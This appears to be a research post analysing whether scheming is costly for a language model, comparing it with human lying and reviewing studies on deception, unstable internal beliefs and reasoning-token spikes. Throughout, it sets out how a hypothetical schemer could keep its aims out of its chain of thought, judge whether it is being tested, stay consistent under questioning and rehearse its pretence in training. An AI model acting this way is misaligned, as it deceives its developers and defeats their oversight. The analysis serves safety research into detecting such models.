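This is a good reply to anyone who thinks scheming would take too much effort to be possible, but a weaker one to Carlsmith, who asks whether training would favour an honest model over a schemer. If training is sensitive enough, even the small extra effort of scheming could tip it towards the honest model. People also get away with lies partly because observers are bad at spotting them, but developers have advantages that the husband's wife doesn't. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times, record its activations, and repeat a situation with one detail changed.

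### The closest human case

Most experiments on human lying are a poor guide to scheming, because participants lie on about half of the questions. A schemer could be honest nearly all the time, like a husband keeping a secret. It would have to hide its aims only when someone asked about them or when it had a chance to act on them.

But most people with secrets aren't waiting for an opportunity. The closest human case is probably an undercover officer, who is waiting for one and also has to judge whether anyone suspects him. But the officer has to avoid slipping back into the way he talked before his assignment, whereas a model may have no other manner to suppress. Its scheming might consist only of what it would do in a few rare situations. A model also has no obvious counterpart to the isolation and divided loyalty that seem to cause much of an officer's distress.

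People are slower and less accurate at lying when most of their answers are true, apparently in part because they lose track of the goal of lying. A long run of honest answers might also make a language model more likely to tell the truth by mistake, because models tend to continue the pattern of the text so far. Researchers could test this by telling a model to lie, either after ten honest answers or after ten lies, and comparing its error rates.

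### The same computation for every token

A person who needs longer to lie can take longer, but a standard language model can't spend more computation on a single token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes roughly 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 16 billion operations, whether the next word is "Canberra" or "Melbourne". (Looking back at earlier text adds some more, but the amount depends on the length of the text and not on whether it is true. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, in which case N counts only that part.)

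A one-word lie therefore has no equivalent of the 115-millisecond delay. If lying costs a model anything, the cost has to take one of these forms:

- Extra tokens. The model may write more reasoning before it lies. A hundred more tokens would take an 8-billion-parameter model about 1.6 trillion operations, and developers may be able to read them.
- Displaced capacity. Each layer has a fixed number of attention heads and a fixed amount of room in its lists of numbers. Whatever the model uses for deception isn't available for its task.
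- Used-up serial steps. When each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the whole calculation has to fit into the available layers. If a model spends ten layers deciding whether to lie, it has fewer left for working out a good answer.

A lie takes capacity from a model's other work only if that work would have used it. When Llama lied about the capital of Australia, it prepared the lie at the template tokens, which it has to process anyway. Huan and colleagues say that models "steal compute" there. The lie needed no extra tokens and may not have displaced any other work.

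More complicated deceptions are probably different. Smith and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the models of the time struggled to carry out complicated deceptive plans without a long chain of thought, where they reliably stated their intention to deceive. This is one of the better reasons to expect a cost, because a written plan uses tokens and can give the schemer away. But the finding may not hold for more capable models. Huan and colleagues found that larger models and models that reason better are better at lying, and a deeper network can do more steps before it has to write anything down.

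### The six costs compared

The husband who said he was working late had to do six things. The table shows what a scheming language model would have to do instead.

| What the husband does | What a schemer would do | Where a cost could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the truth | Much the same as an honest model | Little or no extra cost |
| Decides to lie | Works out, perhaps only once, that good behaviour serves its aims | Serial steps or extra tokens |
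| Builds a false story | The same, but only when someone asks about its aims or it has sabotage to cover up | Extra tokens |
| Holds back the truth | Keeps its aims out of its answers and its written reasoning | Displaced capacity, occasional slips |
| Remembers what he said | Looks back at the text, but has to keep track of any unwritten plan | Serial steps, or a plan that changes |
| Watches himself and his wife | Judges whether it is in a test and what its overseers can see | Extra tokens or serial steps |

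Recalling the truth adds little work for a scheming model, because an honest model also has to retrieve the facts. The schemer may need to keep the truth available while it writes something else, but it can reuse its activations from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to keep repeating the truth to itself as a person might to remember a phone number.

Deciding to scheme could also take little computation. Carlsmith suggests that a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out every time. But once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour on its own, training might remove the aims that led to it, and the model would no longer be scheming. Looking for opportunities is harder to replace with a stored conclusion, because whether one exists depends on the situation.

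Inventing a story should be easy for a model, since it learned to write by predicting human text, including fiction. Keeping the story consistent may be harder. Suppose a schemer hides a flaw in a line of code, and investigators ask a thousand copies of the model separately why the line is there, much as police question accomplices in separate rooms. If the line had an honest purpose, the copies could all find it in the code. Copies covering up the flaw would each have to invent a purpose, and because the software picks tokens partly at random, they might invent different ones unless one excuse was obvious enough for all of them to think of it.

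A model has no face or voice to control, but it may have more to hide than a person does. Its developers can often read its chain of thought, so a schemer that reasons in writing has to keep its aims out of its reasoning as well as its answers. A husband would find it much harder to lie to his wife if she could read his thoughts while he prepared his answer.

The hardest part of scheming for an AI may be judging its audience. An undercover officer can look around the room, phone a colleague or go home and think, but a model has only its training, the text it receives and the results of any tools it uses, and its developers can fake much of this. It may still recognise a crude test, since staged opportunities can be suspiciously convenient.

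### Holding back the truth in a shared workspace

When a person lies, the truth and the lie might compete for limited mental space. It is unclear whether a model has to suppress the truth to lie, but there is some evidence that models have a counterpart to that limited space.

According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work automatically but makes a small part of the information it processes available to many systems at once. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), published by Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that people can describe this information, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have developed something that works similarly.

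They found it with a new tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the tool identifies which concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring how its activations affect what it eventually writes, averaged across many contexts. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) says the reportable part lies in a band of intermediate layers. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain. They wrote their commentary after several discussions with one of the Anthropic researchers while the work was still changing, so it isn't an independent replication.

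If this space has little room, a lie and the truth behind it might crowd out other things the model needs for its task. But the space may have enough room for all of them. To show that lying interferes with a model's other work in this way, researchers would have to find that lying puts more into the space and that the model then does worse at something else that depends on the space. A schemer might also use the space very little. On an ordinary day it has no reason to think about its aim, and good behaviour that training has made automatic wouldn't need to pass through the space.

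### Keeping an unwritten choice

A model can reread the exact words of its earlier lies as long as they are still in the text it is working from. This spares it one of the main burdens on human liars, which is remembering what they said. The husband may forget which client he claimed to be worrying about, but a model that had told the same lie could copy the name from earlier in the conversation. It loses this advantage in a new conversation unless the earlier text was saved where it can access it.

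The situation is different for things a model hasn't written down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a version of Twenty Questions to test whether a model keeps to a choice it hasn't written down. The model saw ten numbers or ten things from various categories, secretly chose one, and answered yes/no questions from another model trying to guess it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so the question couldn't affect the main game.

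If the model had made a choice and kept it, its answer would have stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of turns on which the answer changed.

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Things | Things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | – | 23% | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

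The answer changed at least once in almost every game. Random token selection can't explain this for the models without reasoning, because the researchers set them to always pick the most likely token. The choice held steady only when it was in the text. The exact percentages are less certain because many games branched from one another and shared their early turns. All four models also date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

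Reasoning made the choice less steady in three of the six comparisons, which is surprising because the model could have written its choice in its reasoning. Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overthink simple tasks. Another possibility is that the model couldn't see its earlier reasoning on later turns, since many chat systems delete it after each reply.

The models may never have chosen an item. They could have given answers consistent with the conversation so far, then picked an item that fit those answers when asked to name it. A person playing Twenty Questions could cheat in the same way, but keeping track of which items are still possible is more work than remembering one.

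A schemer's basic aim probably wouldn't have this problem. A model's parameters don't favour one random number over another, but they would store an aim acquired in training, making it available in every forward pass, as facts are. *The MASK Benchmark* cites evidence that a model that has learned a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, uses it consistently across different prompts. The details of a plan would be harder to keep track of. If a schemer decides to put a flaw in the third of five files, it has to write that down, keep it in its activations or work it out again when it reaches the file. A simple rule, such as acting whenever it sees a certain kind of message, could be stored in the parameters and wouldn't have to be remembered in this way.

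Smith and colleagues argue that models' beliefs are also much less stable than those of people or animals, because a change in the prompt can alter them. If models' aims are equally easy to change, a schemer might pursue an aim in one conversation and not have it at all in the next. That could make scheming less effective, but it would also make scheming harder for developers to detect.

### No fatigue, fear or brooding

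Some burdens on human liars have no clear counterpart in a model. Smith and colleagues point out that interrogators can exploit the stress that often comes with lying, though some people lie without feeling any. A language model has no racing heart or trembling voice. Researchers disagree about whether it could have anything like feelings, but training can teach it to write calmly either way.

A model doesn't get tired. In ordinary use, answering questions doesn't change its parameters, so even if people's self-control does run out after a day of pretending, there is no reason to expect a model's to. Its behaviour can still drift over a long conversation, because each forward pass has more text to process, but starting a new conversation removes that effect.

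Language models probably don't brood over secrets as people do. A secret seems to weigh on people mostly because they think about it when they aren't hiding it from anyone. A language model does no computation between requests, so it can't dwell on a secret then. A model working alone on a long task could keep returning to its hidden aim, but this would use tokens or capacity that it could have used for the task. A scheming model would return to its aim on purpose when it checked for opportunities, whereas people's thoughts about their secrets mostly come uninvited.

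### Rehearsal on a vast scale

A model gets far more practice than any human liar. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, people almost closed the gap between lying and telling the truth after 360 practice lies. Developers may train a model on millions of tasks, adjusting its parameters each time to make successful behaviour more likely. A model that schemed from an early stage could therefore practise its pretence in a very wide range of situations.

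A scheming AI would mostly practise good behaviour, and an honest model gets just as much practice at that. The schemer would get much less practice at the parts of scheming that an honest model doesn't need, because it would see few real opportunities to misbehave during training, perhaps none. If it took a fake opportunity and its developers noticed, they would train it not to do so again.

A scheming AI's practice at lying might also fail to transfer. People who rehearse a lie tell it faster but get no better at answering new questions. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its secret number more consistently in a number game, and its answer then changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%. But the trained model contradicted itself in its yes/no answers as often as before, and they report its results only on that game.

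A model trained on millions of varied tasks is much more likely to cope with something new than a student who has practised lying about six items. But a real opportunity to escape would be unlike almost anything in the model's training, and the model might get only one attempt.

### What researchers have measured

Some studies now measure how reasoning length and accuracy change when models lie, but they don't directly measure the burden of scheming.

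*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the number of reasoning tokens as the counterpart of human reaction time. There is some basis for this, since models write more reasoning on problems that take people longer to solve. Reasoning tokens spiked when the researchers prompted models to answer untruthfully, which is the closest thing so far to a lie effect in language models.

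The extra tokens might not come from lying itself. A request for a false answer is unusual, and a model may spend tokens working out what the user wants or whether it should comply. As with the experiments on Llama, a fairer comparison would use a request that rules out the true answer without asking for a lie. We also can't infer from this result how much reasoning a model would need for a lie it chose to tell.

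*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) found that letting models reason made them more honest, across different sizes and several model families. The paper contrasts this with evidence that people become less honest when they have time to deliberate, though that evidence is mixed. The content of the reasoning often didn't predict what the model would do, so it doesn't fully explain why the models became more honest.

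Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, regenerating the answer or adding noise to the activations was more likely to turn a deceptive answer into an honest one than the reverse. They suggest that honesty is the models' more stable default, and that writing out reasoning gives a model more chances to return to it.

These results are compatible with a spike in reasoning tokens because, as with people, how often a model lies is a separate question from how much work a lie takes. If Yuan and colleagues are right, deception could be difficult in a way that reaction times wouldn't reveal, because a model would need something to keep it from slipping back into honesty. But their explanation depends on honesty being the default, and deception might be just as stable in a model that training had made into a schemer.

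Huan and colleagues provide the only accuracy figures here. They pushed Llama's activations towards lying or honesty and then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Llama scored 61.3% without a push, 57.1% when pushed towards lying, and 59.4% and 59.7% with two different pushes towards honesty.

A model pushed towards lying may do worse on an exam because it gives wrong answers even when it has worked out the right ones, so the drop in its score doesn't necessarily show that lying takes up capacity it needed for the exam. Pushing the model towards honesty also lowered its scores, though by less, which suggests that interfering with the activations does some damage in either direction.

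To measure the cost of scheming itself, researchers would need to compare a schemer with an honest model of equal ability. They could start with two copies of the same model, train one to have a hidden aim, and give both the same ordinary work. If the schemer needed more tokens to reach the same accuracy, or did worse when both had to answer without written reasoning, the difference would be an estimate of the cost. They would have to train the honest copy for just as long on something harmless, because extra training alone can change a model's performance. They would also need evidence that the other copy had a hidden aim and hadn't just learned to misbehave in response to a cue. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet establish this with confidence.
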